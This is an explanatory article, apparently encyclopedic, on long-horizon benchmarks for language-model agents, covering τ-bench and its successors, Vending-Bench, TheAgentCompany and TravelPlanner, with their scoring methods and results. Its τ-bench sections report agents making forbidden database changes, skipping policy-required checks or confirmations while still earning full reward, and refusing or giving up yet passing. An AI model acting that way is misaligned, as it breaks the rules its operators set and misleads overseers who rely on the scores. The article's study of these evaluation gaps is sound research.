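# Long-horizon benchmarks for language-model agents: what τ-bench, Vending-Bench, TheAgentCompany and TravelPlanner measure

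## What a long-horizon agent benchmark is

A long-horizon agent benchmark is a standard test in which a language model carries out a task that takes many steps. The model works in a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, and a grader scores the result. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to study why they fail.

Four such benchmarks came out between February 2024 and February 2025. In *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), agents plan trips of several days using a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline; the τ (tau) stands for tool, agent and user. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work at an imaginary software firm. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a vending machine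 for months of simulated time.

### From a language model to an agent

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. To make it act, a developer runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. If the model produces a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead.

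In τ-bench's shop, for example, a customer may want to return a water bottle. The model writes the name of the return function, along with the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund. The surrounding software, rather than the model, runs the function on the database and sends the model a line of text with the order's new state or an error.

That software (the loop, the prompts, the tools and any memory) is called the harness, or scaffold. An agent is a model and a harness running together. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Developers often add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps.

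A benchmark score therefore measures the model and its harness together, as Anthropic's engineers also point out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Xu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in two harnesses, and it completed 8.6% of the office tasks in one and 4.0% in the other.

Every model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, counted in tokens (roughly, fragments of words). The prompt grows with each turn of the loop, so a long enough run will outgrow the window. Codex handles this by compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once the prompt passes a set length. Vending-Bench used a cruder method, giving the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, plus a scratchpad and two databases for storing information it might need later.

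### What the benchmark adds

Most earlier tests of language models gave the model a prompt and used a program to compare its response with an answer key. Such a test can show that a model can answer questions about an airline's rules, but not whether it would handle a customer's request to change a flight by asking for the missing details, looking up the booking, finding that the fare doesn't allow changes and offering something else.

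To test that, a benchmark needs a world whose state the agent can change, a task to do in it, and usually other people to interact with. Hiring people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive, so in three of the four benchmarks a language model plays them. This second model, called a simulated user, follows a written brief that the agent can't see. τ-bench's simulated customers cost about 23 cents per retail task. They also phrase the same request differently each time, which lets researchers check whether an agent copes with the variation. But a simulated customer can make mistakes of its own, and these may be counted as the agent's failures.

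The last part is the grader, the program or language model that decides whether a run (one complete attempt at a task) has succeeded. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, an agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. τ-bench's grader also checks the database, comparing its final state with the correct one. Office work produces messier results, and Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge some of them.

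By 2024 the components needed for such tests were available. All but one of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested had built-in support for tool calls, and language models had become good enough to play a plausible customer. Each team saw a different gap in the existing tests. Yao and colleagues objected that in earlier agent tests the user supplied all the information at the start and the agent had no policies to follow. Xie and colleagues objected that planning tests had a single objective and a fixed right answer, which real plans rarely have. Xu and colleagues were responding to a public argument over whether AI would soon automate most human work or hardly any of it. They thought the argument had persisted partly because objective measurements were lacking.

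Backlund and Petersson wanted to know why models that matched people with doctorates on academic questions had not become the "digital co-workers" one might have expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had guessed that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep a task on track for a long time. So for Vending-Bench they chose a job in which each step was easy and only the length made it hard.

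| | τ-bench | Vending-Bench | TheAgentCompany | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Sierra, June 2024 | Andon Labs, February 2025 | Carnegie Mellon University and others, December 2024 | Fudan University, Ohio State University and Meta AI, February 2024 |
| World | Order and booking databases of a shop and an airline | A vending machine business with email, web search and a storeroom | A software firm's internal sites for code, files, projects and chat | A fixed database of almost four million travel records |
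| Task | Settle a customer's requests within a written policy document | Run the business, starting with $500 | Finish one piece of office work | Plan a trip of 3, 5 or 7 days |
| Simulated people | The customer (GPT-4) | Suppliers (GPT-4o); buyers (a demand formula) | Colleagues (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | None |
| Length | At most 30 agent actions | 2,000 messages, about 25 million tokens | About 27 model calls per task for the best agent in the paper | At most 30 steps |
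| What is scored | End state of the database, and facts the customer asked for | Net worth at the end | Checkpoints (intermediate milestones) and full completion | Whether the plan meets every constraint |
| Tasks or runs | 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, at least 3 runs each | One scenario, 5 runs per model | 175 tasks | 1,225 queries, 1,000 of them in the test set |

The last row matters for judging how reliable a score is. TravelPlanner's figures are averages across a thousand different requests, while Vending-Bench's first results come from five runs per model of the same scenario. A single disastrous run therefore changes a model's Vending-Bench average considerably.

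### How long is long?

The lengths in the table are in different units and are hard to convert. In τ-bench, an action is either a tool call or a reply to the customer. In TheAgentCompany, a step is one call to the model. Vending-Bench's 2,000 messages include those the agent receives as well as those it sends. Much of its 25 million tokens must be repetition, since the harness sends up to 30,000 tokens of history with every call. Most Vending-Bench runs still took five to ten hours, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days.

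Step counts also depend on the model behind the agent. The best agent in TheAgentCompany's paper, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 27.2 steps per task. One built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 and finished roughly a third as many tasks, partly because it got stuck in loops. The GPT-4o agent averaged fewer than 15, and Xu and colleagues suspected that it was better at giving up early.

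Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, try to measure a task's length independently of the agent attempting it. They define its intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of useful actions with which a perfect agent could complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if a particular agent takes fifty actions and still fails.

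Even a correct count of steps may not capture what makes a task long. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run in a simulated software company that lasted 98 agent actions and 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Nearly all the rest was waiting for an answer. They prefer to call a task long-horizon when the outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies between steps or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. That seems the most useful definition for comparing these four benchmarks, though it doesn't provide a numerical measure of task length.

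*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the horizon as a property of the task, the context window as a property of the model, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. Any one of these can be large while the others are small. In Vending-Bench, for example, the task runs for months of simulated time, but the agent works from 30,000 tokens of recent history. The models tested could accept at least 100,000.

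A task's length can also be measured by the time a person would need to complete it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses this measure to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes at a fixed rate, often 50%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimates rest on about 230 tasks, from one second to over 20 hours, and are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The method also becomes less useful for comparing models as they improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models were close to solving too much of it for the test to tell them apart.

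Human time would be the natural common unit for the four benchmarks, but there is little data. TravelPlanner's annotators took about 12 minutes per plan, and one person spent five hours on Vending-Bench. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources for a human comparison on TheAgentCompany. Such gaps are normal for the field. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with clean human times for each level of difficulty. Human time is also a limited measure of how hard a task is for agents, since the agents of early 2024 almost never got a TravelPlanner plan entirely right, even though one takes a person only about 12 minutes.

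Thirty actions is not many by 2026 standards. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of command-line work, 17 agents averaged 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes per run. The time limit was 90 minutes, so the average duration probably reflects the limit more than the tasks.

### Four diagnoses, four disagreements

Each team drew a conclusion about what was wrong with the agents of its day:

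- τ-bench: agents are too inconsistent, and follow rules too unreliably, for real applications.
- Vending-Bench: over a long run agents lose the thread, go off on tangents from which they rarely return, and do so for reasons other than a full context window.
- TheAgentCompany: agents can finish a fair share of the simpler tasks alone, but do badly when the work involves dealing with colleagues or complicated office software.
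- TravelPlanner: agents cannot keep many constraints in view at once while they are still gathering information.

These findings partly reflect how each team built its test. An agent can't show poor social skills in TravelPlanner, because there is nobody to talk to, and a task capped at thirty actions leaves little room for the gradual breakdown that Backlund and Petersson observed. The findings are compatible within their limits, and the real disagreements are about other matters.

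One disagreement is over why longer tasks fail more often. Small errors may add up, so that the risk of failure rises predictably with the number of steps. Or agents may work well until something causes derailment, where they stop pursuing the goal and return to it late or never.

The meaning of a low score also depends on how much of the failure the benchmark itself causes, through a simulated user that makes mistakes, a faulty grader or a poorly designed harness. The score means much less if a competent person would have failed the same task.

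The benchmarks also differ on whether breaking rules counts as failing. τ-bench requires the agent to follow a policy document as part of the task, while Vending-Bench's main score is how much money the agent has, regardless of how it got the money.

It is unclear how well any of these scores predict performance in real work. Xu and colleagues used a US government database of occupations to choose their setting but wrote the tasks themselves, and they warn against concluding from the results that any particular job is about to disappear.

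## τ-bench: whether an agent succeeds every time

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly thousands of times, for customers who all word it differently. Sierra, which builds such agents for businesses, designed τ-bench around that need. Yao and colleagues found that agents broke rules, and that an agent could settle a request in one conversation and fail at the same request in the next. An average success rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so they introduced a measure called pass^k that does.

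### The shop and the airline

τ-bench has two domains, retail and airline, each with its own database, tools and rules. The 115 retail tasks use a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database. Customers want to cancel or modify a pending order, return or exchange a delivered one, correct an address or get some information. The 50 airline tasks use a database of 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. There the agent has 13 tools, 6 of which can change the database, and customers want to book, change or cancel flights or get refunds.

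Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. The agent finds out what it contains through tool calls, and the customer learns about it only from the agent's messages. Yao and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole state of the world. The state consists of the database and the customer. The agent acts on the database with tool calls and on the customer with messages. Program code fixes the effects of each tool call, while the customer's replies are partly random.

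The harness puts the policy document in the agent's prompt. The retail rules are fairly simple. A customer can cancel or modify a pending order only once, and return or exchange a delivered order only once. An exchange must be for another version of the same product, such as a larger water bottle.

The airline rules are more complicated. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, and the rules limit how customers can combine payment methods. Passengers can't change a basic economy ticket, but they can cancel one within 24 hours of booking. In one of the paper's examples, a customer with a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The agent has to refuse the change, notice that the customer booked less than a day ago, and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

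The tools enforce only some of these rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the tool for booking flights accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent has to work out the right number from the policy.

The simulated customer's prompt contains its instructions and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. A run normally ends when the simulated customer is satisfied and outputs a stop marker, but it can also end when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation (*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, 2026).

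### A return or an exchange

One retail customer, Mei Davis, has an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. According to her brief, she wants to return the bottle and exchange the bed and chair for the cheapest versions available, and she should mention both requests together. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

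To succeed, an agent has to identify Davis, find the order, and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. It then looks up the cheapest versions of the bed and chair and calculates that the exchange would save her $41.64 and returning the bottle would save her $54.04. After hearing both figures, Davis should choose the return. The agent asks her to confirm and then calls the return tool.

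The agent and customer can reach that point by many routes. The agent may look up the products before or after mentioning the rule, and Davis may phrase her request differently. But the outcome must be the same each time, because the grader has only one correct database to compare with. Without her stated preference for the larger saving, Davis might choose the return in one conversation and the exchange in another, and the grader would mark one of two good runs as a failure.

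Yao and colleagues therefore spent much of their effort on the briefs. They wrote a first version, ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and removed any ambiguity it revealed, repeating this until they were sure that only one end state was possible. If a brief left out a payment preference, for example, the customer might name a different card each time. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded. They acknowledge that using one model to refine the tasks introduces some bias.

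### What the grader checks

The score for a run, called the reward, is a product of two numbers:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The action factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The output factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, which in Davis's case means the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Because the factors are multiplied, there is no partial credit. An agent that returns the bottle correctly but never mentions $41.64 scores 0, as does an agent that cancels the wrong order.

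Grading by database comparison is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. The alternative is to have a language model judge the transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that they agreed on only 56.2%. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run, but the database comparison failed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs with forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when Im gave it the policy document.

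The database comparison is weak because it doesn't check how the agent reached the final state. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything. If the agent returns Davis's bottle without asking, the database ends up the same as if it had asked, and the run can still earn full reward. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient.

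Some of the violations that the reward doesn't catch are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two duplicate reservations and earned full reward, but broke two rules. It called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same message, and it made a forbidden subjective comment by telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

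Skipping a check is more serious. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in successful runs, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its database changes in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail without first looking up something the rules required it to check. An earlier study by Rabinovich and colleagues, which Im cites, put the airline figure at 8 to 17%. In these cases the agent guessed correctly, but the same guess might have been wrong for a different customer. τ-bench scores therefore probably overstate how well agents follow rules, which strengthens Yao and colleagues' argument.

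An agent can also pass some tasks without changing the database. When the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final database is usually the same as the starting one. An agent that refuses for a bad reason, or gives up, can therefore pass along with one that correctly applied the policy.

### Succeeding k times out of k

Researchers who test programming models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This suits code because a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A customer can't discard an attempt in which the agent cancelled their flight by mistake. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged across tasks.

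To estimate it, suppose that researchers run one task n times and the agent succeeds c times. They could take the success rate c/n and raise it to the power k, but for k above 1 this gives too high a value on average. Yao and colleagues count groups of runs instead. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n, where C(n, k) is the number of combinations. Of those groups, C(c, k) consist entirely of successes. The estimate for the task is the share of groups with no failure in them:

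pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If p is the agent's true chance of success on the task, any group of k independent runs has a chance p^k of being all successes. The formula averages over every possible group, so its expected value is also p^k, even though the groups overlap.

Pass@k follows from the same reasoning. A group contains at least one success unless all k of its runs come from the n − c failures, so:

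pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds on a task in 3 of 4 runs, 3 of the 6 possible pairs of runs are two successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Squaring the success rate would instead give 0.5625. Only one run failed, so every pair includes a success and pass@2 is 1. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, 0.75. By k = 4, pass^k has fallen to 0, while pass@k is still 1.

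The last step is to average over all the tasks. The resulting pass^k can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their runs. If one always succeeds at the same half of the tasks and fails at the rest, its pass^8 is still 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its pass^8 is about 0.4%. A company could safely give the first agent the requests it can handle, but it couldn't rely on the second on any task.

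Pass^k is an average across tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks an agent handles reliably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it also hides changes on individual tasks, since improvements on some can cancel out declines on others. A company choosing which requests to automate would need the results for each task.

### The 2024 scores

These are the success rates (pass^1) for eight of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested:

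| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

Most models did worse on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks, as one would expect from the rules. Mixtral was an exception, scoring nearly as well as GPT-4o in the airline domain but less than a third as well in retail. This is probably because an agent can pass some airline tasks by leaving the database unchanged, which a weak agent may do without understanding why it should.

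Changing how the agent acted helped less than changing the model. The strongest models did best with their built-in tool calling. They did worse when they had to write actions as plain text, although writing out their reasoning before each action recovered part of the loss. Giving the tool-calling agents an extra "think" function made no difference. Yao and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had no training in reasoning that way.

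The main evidence of inconsistency is GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail, which was below 25%. In Sierra's announcement of the benchmark, Yao and colleagues explain that the agent had only about a one-in-four chance of resolving the same issue for eight different customers. This figure is an average across tasks. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

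Most of the variation between runs of the same task probably came from the simulated customer. The agent's model ran at temperature 0, where it nearly always picks the most likely next piece of text, while the customer ran at temperature 1, where replies vary much more. The database and the brief stayed the same, so an agent that succeeded once and failed the next time had usually received the same request in different words, a difference a human employee would hardly notice.

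Yao and colleagues later published a table with the benchmark's code that gives results for up to four runs. GPT-4o's retail score falls from 60.4% for one run to 38.3% when it must succeed in all four. The score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 69.2% to 46.2%. In the airline domain, GPT-4o falls from 42.0% to 20.0% and Claude from 46.0% to 22.5%.

These figures don't clearly show whether Claude was more consistent or just better. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates the tasks into Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing pass^k by pass^1. The result can be read as the chance that an agent that has succeeded in one run of a task will succeed in k − 1 more. For four runs, this works out at 63% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude in retail, and 48% and 49% in the airline domain. Claude was clearly the better agent, but only slightly more consistent.

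Newer models have much higher average scores. Within a year of the launch, Sierra reported that the best ones were passing 80% in retail, and it has since replaced the benchmark with τ²-bench and τ³-bench, which add new domains and voice calls. Scores still drop when a model has to succeed in every run. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated agent tasks scored 81.6% on τ²-bench's retail tasks in one run, but only 56.1% when it had to succeed in all four.

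The τ-bench results show that an agent can be unreliable even on short tasks, but not that agents become less consistent as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that τ-bench's tasks take only minutes and that Yao and colleagues didn't treat task length as a variable.

### Why GPT-4o failed

To find out what was going wrong, Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o run of each retail task and read the 40 that had failed. In 4 of them the fault lay in the customer's brief, which contained a typo or an ambiguity that they then fixed. They blamed the agent for the other 36 and sorted them by the kind of mistake:

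- In 12 runs the agent called a suitable tool but filled in a wrong detail.
- In 8 it gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 9 it made the wrong decision, usually because it had misunderstood or ignored a rule.
- In 7 it dealt with only part of the request.

Wrong details and wrong information together account for about 55% of the failures. In one of these runs, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than battery or USB. Only one lamp in the inventory fitted, and the agent did not find it. In other runs, the agent left out a tracking number or added up a total incorrectly. A wrong price can also lead the customer to cancel or exchange something.

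Weaker models made cruder mistakes, such as calling a tool with an order, product, item or user number that didn't exist. GPT-4o made 0.46 such calls per task. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 2.08, and 6.34 when it had to write its actions as text without any reasoning.

Stronger models still get details wrong. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents across several benchmarks, includes examples from the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5 entered the number of paid bags as zero when it should have charged another customer $50 for an extra bag.

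Wrong decisions, which made up 25% of the failures, bear most directly on rule-following. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items from the same order. Under the policy, the agent must first collect all the items into a list, because it can call the exchange tool only once per order. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and so could no longer exchange the other.

In the remaining 19%, the agent left the request unfinished. For example, a customer asked it to correct the address on all her orders, and it stopped after checking one. Success rates also fell as tasks required more database changes. Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that agents need better memory and a more systematic way of working through a request.

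The simulated customers were partly to blame in these runs. The one with two items to exchange agreed to exchange a single item first, and the one with the lamp accepted the agent's choice without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers have a wide range of abilities and can't be expected to know a shop's rules, so the agent has to cope. That seems fair for the exchange, since the customer couldn't have known about the limit, but it is less convincing for the lamp, because many real customers would check the features before agreeing.

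The breakdown supports only part of the paper's diagnosis. More than half of GPT-4o's failures were mistakes in reading the database or reporting its contents, which someone could spot without seeing the policy. But the sample comes from retail, where the rules are easy, so it may understate how much trouble rules cause in general.

### Taking the policy away

Yao and colleagues tested rule-following more directly by deleting the policy document from the agent's prompt and rerunning the tasks. If an agent had been relying on the document, its score should fall.

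In the airline domain, removing the policy from the prompt cut GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 10.8%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 10.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4o had evidently been using the rules at least some of the time, while GPT-3.5 had gained little from them. An agent can't guess the airline's baggage allowances from common sense, so it is bound to get many of these tasks wrong if it doesn't use the policy.

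In retail, by contrast, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 percentage points, from 61.2% to 56.8%, and GPT-3.5 lost 5.5. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of the retail successes came from common-sense use of the tools, and that the agents may not have been making full use of the policy.

The tools may explain part of the difference. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that check a domain's rules from tools that check only whether a request is well formed. A retail tool that cancels only pending orders returns an error for any other order, and the agent can learn the rule from that error. An airline tool that checks only whether the reservation exists will carry out a forbidden cancellation. To the extent that the retail tools enforce the rules, the agent loses less in retail when the document is deleted, so the small drop there is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was ignoring the document.

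The test also measures how much the policy document helps the agent, which is different from how often the agent obeys it. With the full policy in its prompt, GPT-4o still failed about two thirds of its airline runs. Some of those failures were due to flawed tasks. A Princeton University group re-examined the 50 airline tasks and kept only 26 for its cleaned-up version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

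Small differences between these scores don't mean much. The paper gives GPT-4o's airline score as 35.2% in the main results and 33.2% in the policy test, without explaining the difference, and as 36.7% in a comparison of ways to simulate the customer. With 50 tasks and three runs of each, two percentage points amount to three runs out of 150. GPT-4o's 22-point fall in the airline domain is much too large to be chance, but its 4.4-point fall in retail could be.

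## τ²-bench and τ³-bench: users who act, voice calls and document search

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk to the agent, which makes all the changes itself. In technical support, however, the customer has the faulty device, and the agent can only explain what to do with it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a domain for this situation, a mobile phone company's help desk, and kept the retail and airline domains with corrected tasks. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds live voice calls and a bank whose rules the agent has to look up.

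### A customer with a phone

In the telecom domain, the agent has 13 tools for the company's customer records. Six of these tools can change the records, for example by switching on roaming for a line. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone. Half read something, such as the status bar, and half change something, such as airplane mode. Neither side can use the other's tools.

Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the model behind τ-bench to two players. "Decentralized" means that both act on the same world, each with its own partial view. The model has these parts:

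- The state S is the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the run so far.
- The actions A_i are what player i (agent or customer) can do in a turn, which is either to call one of its own tools or to send a message from the set of possible messages M.
- The observations O_i are what player i sees, namely the output of its own tool calls and the other player's messages.
- The transition function T determines the next state and observations after each action.
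- The reward R is a single number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state.
- The instructions U are the customer's brief and the agent's policy document.

The agent learns about the phone only from the customer's reports, and can repair it only by telling the customer what to do. The simulated customer is prompted to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to do only one thing at a time, so that it doesn't solve the problem unaided.

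In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for several hours. Before the run, the setup code turned on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card. The agent finds Smith's account by his phone number and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see signal bars. Smith checks the phone's network status. The output also lists the SIM card as invalid, but he mentions only what the agent asked about. He turns airplane mode off and still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The phone then shows full signal, and Smith ends the conversation.

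The paper also shows an agent solving this task alone, with control of the phone. It makes eight tool calls and sends no messages, and a single status check reveals both faults. When the agent had to work through a customer, it needed another question to find the second fault.

### Assembling tasks from faults

Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's customer briefs by hand, but a program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check whether the fix worked. For airplane mode, the functions turn the mode on, turn it off and test whether the phone has service.

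Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups of mutually exclusive or alternative faults. The program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group and joining their functions. It then confirms that the full set of fixes solves the task and that the problem persists until the last fix. From the resulting 2,285 tasks, they chose 114 with a balanced mix of complaints and numbers of faults. Each chosen task combines two to nine faults. Complaints about having no service take 2.3 actions to resolve on average, mobile data problems 4.3 and picture-message problems 6.0.

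The grader runs only the checking functions, so the agent can repair the phone in any order, and the wording of the brief matters less than it did in τ-bench. The simulated customer made mistakes that ruined the run in 6% of telecom conversations, compared with 12% in retail and 13% in airline. As in τ-bench, though, an agent can skip a step the policy requires and still pass.

### Working alone or guiding someone

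Telecom was hard for the 2025 models. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail runs and 56% of airline runs, but only 34% of telecom runs. o4-mini succeeded in 42% of telecom runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 49%.

A failure here could mean that the agent didn't work out what was wrong with the phone, or that it did but couldn't get the customer to fix it. Barres and colleagues tried to separate these by running GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks under three conditions. In the normal one, the agent guides the customer. In the second, it gets a ticket describing the problem and works alone, using its own tools and the customer's. In the third, it guides the customer but receives the correct sequence of tool calls in advance.

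GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points when it had to guide a customer instead of working alone, and o4-mini's fell by 25. Both models did better when given the correct sequence of actions, and o4-mini gained more.

Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks, over and above reasoning. Working with a customer did lower success rates substantially, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and about 25 for o4-mini. But adding these drops back to the normal scores implies that GPT-4.1 succeeded in only about 52% of runs when working alone, and o4-mini in about 67%. GPT-4.1's failure rate when working alone, about 48%, was therefore much larger than the 18 points that the customer added. For o4-mini, the two figures were closer, at about 33% and 25 points.

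An agent working alone also gets more information. It reads the phone's full output, as in Smith's case, and its ticket states what counts as success. Part of the 18- and 25-point differences may reflect this extra information rather than difficulty in giving instructions.

Longer repairs were harder whether agents worked with a customer or alone. With a customer, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents working alone did better, but their advantage shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Agents were also more successful with a 41-year-old office administrator who uses a phone daily than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who panics at technical terms. Customers given no description were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder.

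### A bank with 698 documents

In the older domains, the policy document is in the agent's prompt and the harness lists every tool. A real company's rules may fill hundreds of documents, and its staff have to know where to look. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built τ³-bench's banking domain to test whether agents can find the information they need. It has 97 tasks and 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens, which cover products, fees and internal procedures. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find them there before it can use them.

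In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent needs to request the increase first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

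Shi and colleagues tested several ways of finding documents: search by meaning, search by keyword, and a command line that let the agent browse the documents as files. GPT-5.2 with the command line had the best result, 25.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7%. When an agent had to succeed in all four runs of a task, the highest score with any search method was 13.4%.

In another test, the prompt contained exactly the necessary documents, so the agent didn't have to search. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 39.7% and GPT-5.2's to 32.7%. GPT-5.2 gained only about 7 points, so most of its failures would have happened even if it hadn't had to search. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the best score was about 12%. Without any documents, the average was about 2%.

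A language model sorted the failed runs by cause. In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unjustified assumption, such as assuming a question about referral bonuses was about credit cards when other accounts offered them too. In about 14.5%, it misjudged how products affect one another. For example, it recommended a credit card that raises the interest on a savings account when another account paid more without the card. In about 4%, it accepted a customer's false statement without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute.

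Success rates also don't measure how long a customer has to wait. GPT-5.2 with the command line took about nine times as long per task as Claude Opus 4.5 and scored nearly the same.

### Talking instead of typing

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, turned 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. The calls are full-duplex, so both sides can speak and listen at the same time. The harness divides each call into slices of a fifth of a second, and the agent and the simulated caller exchange audio in each slice. Simulated time can pause between slices, so a slow but capable language model can play the caller.

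Each voice agent took the calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, don't interrupt and have no background noise. In the realistic condition, callers have various accents and phone from noisy places on a bad line. They cough, interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" and say "hold on" to somebody else in the room.

These are the success rates, with the clean condition first and the realistic one second for each voice agent:

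| | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice | Google voice | xAI voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% | 51% / 38% |

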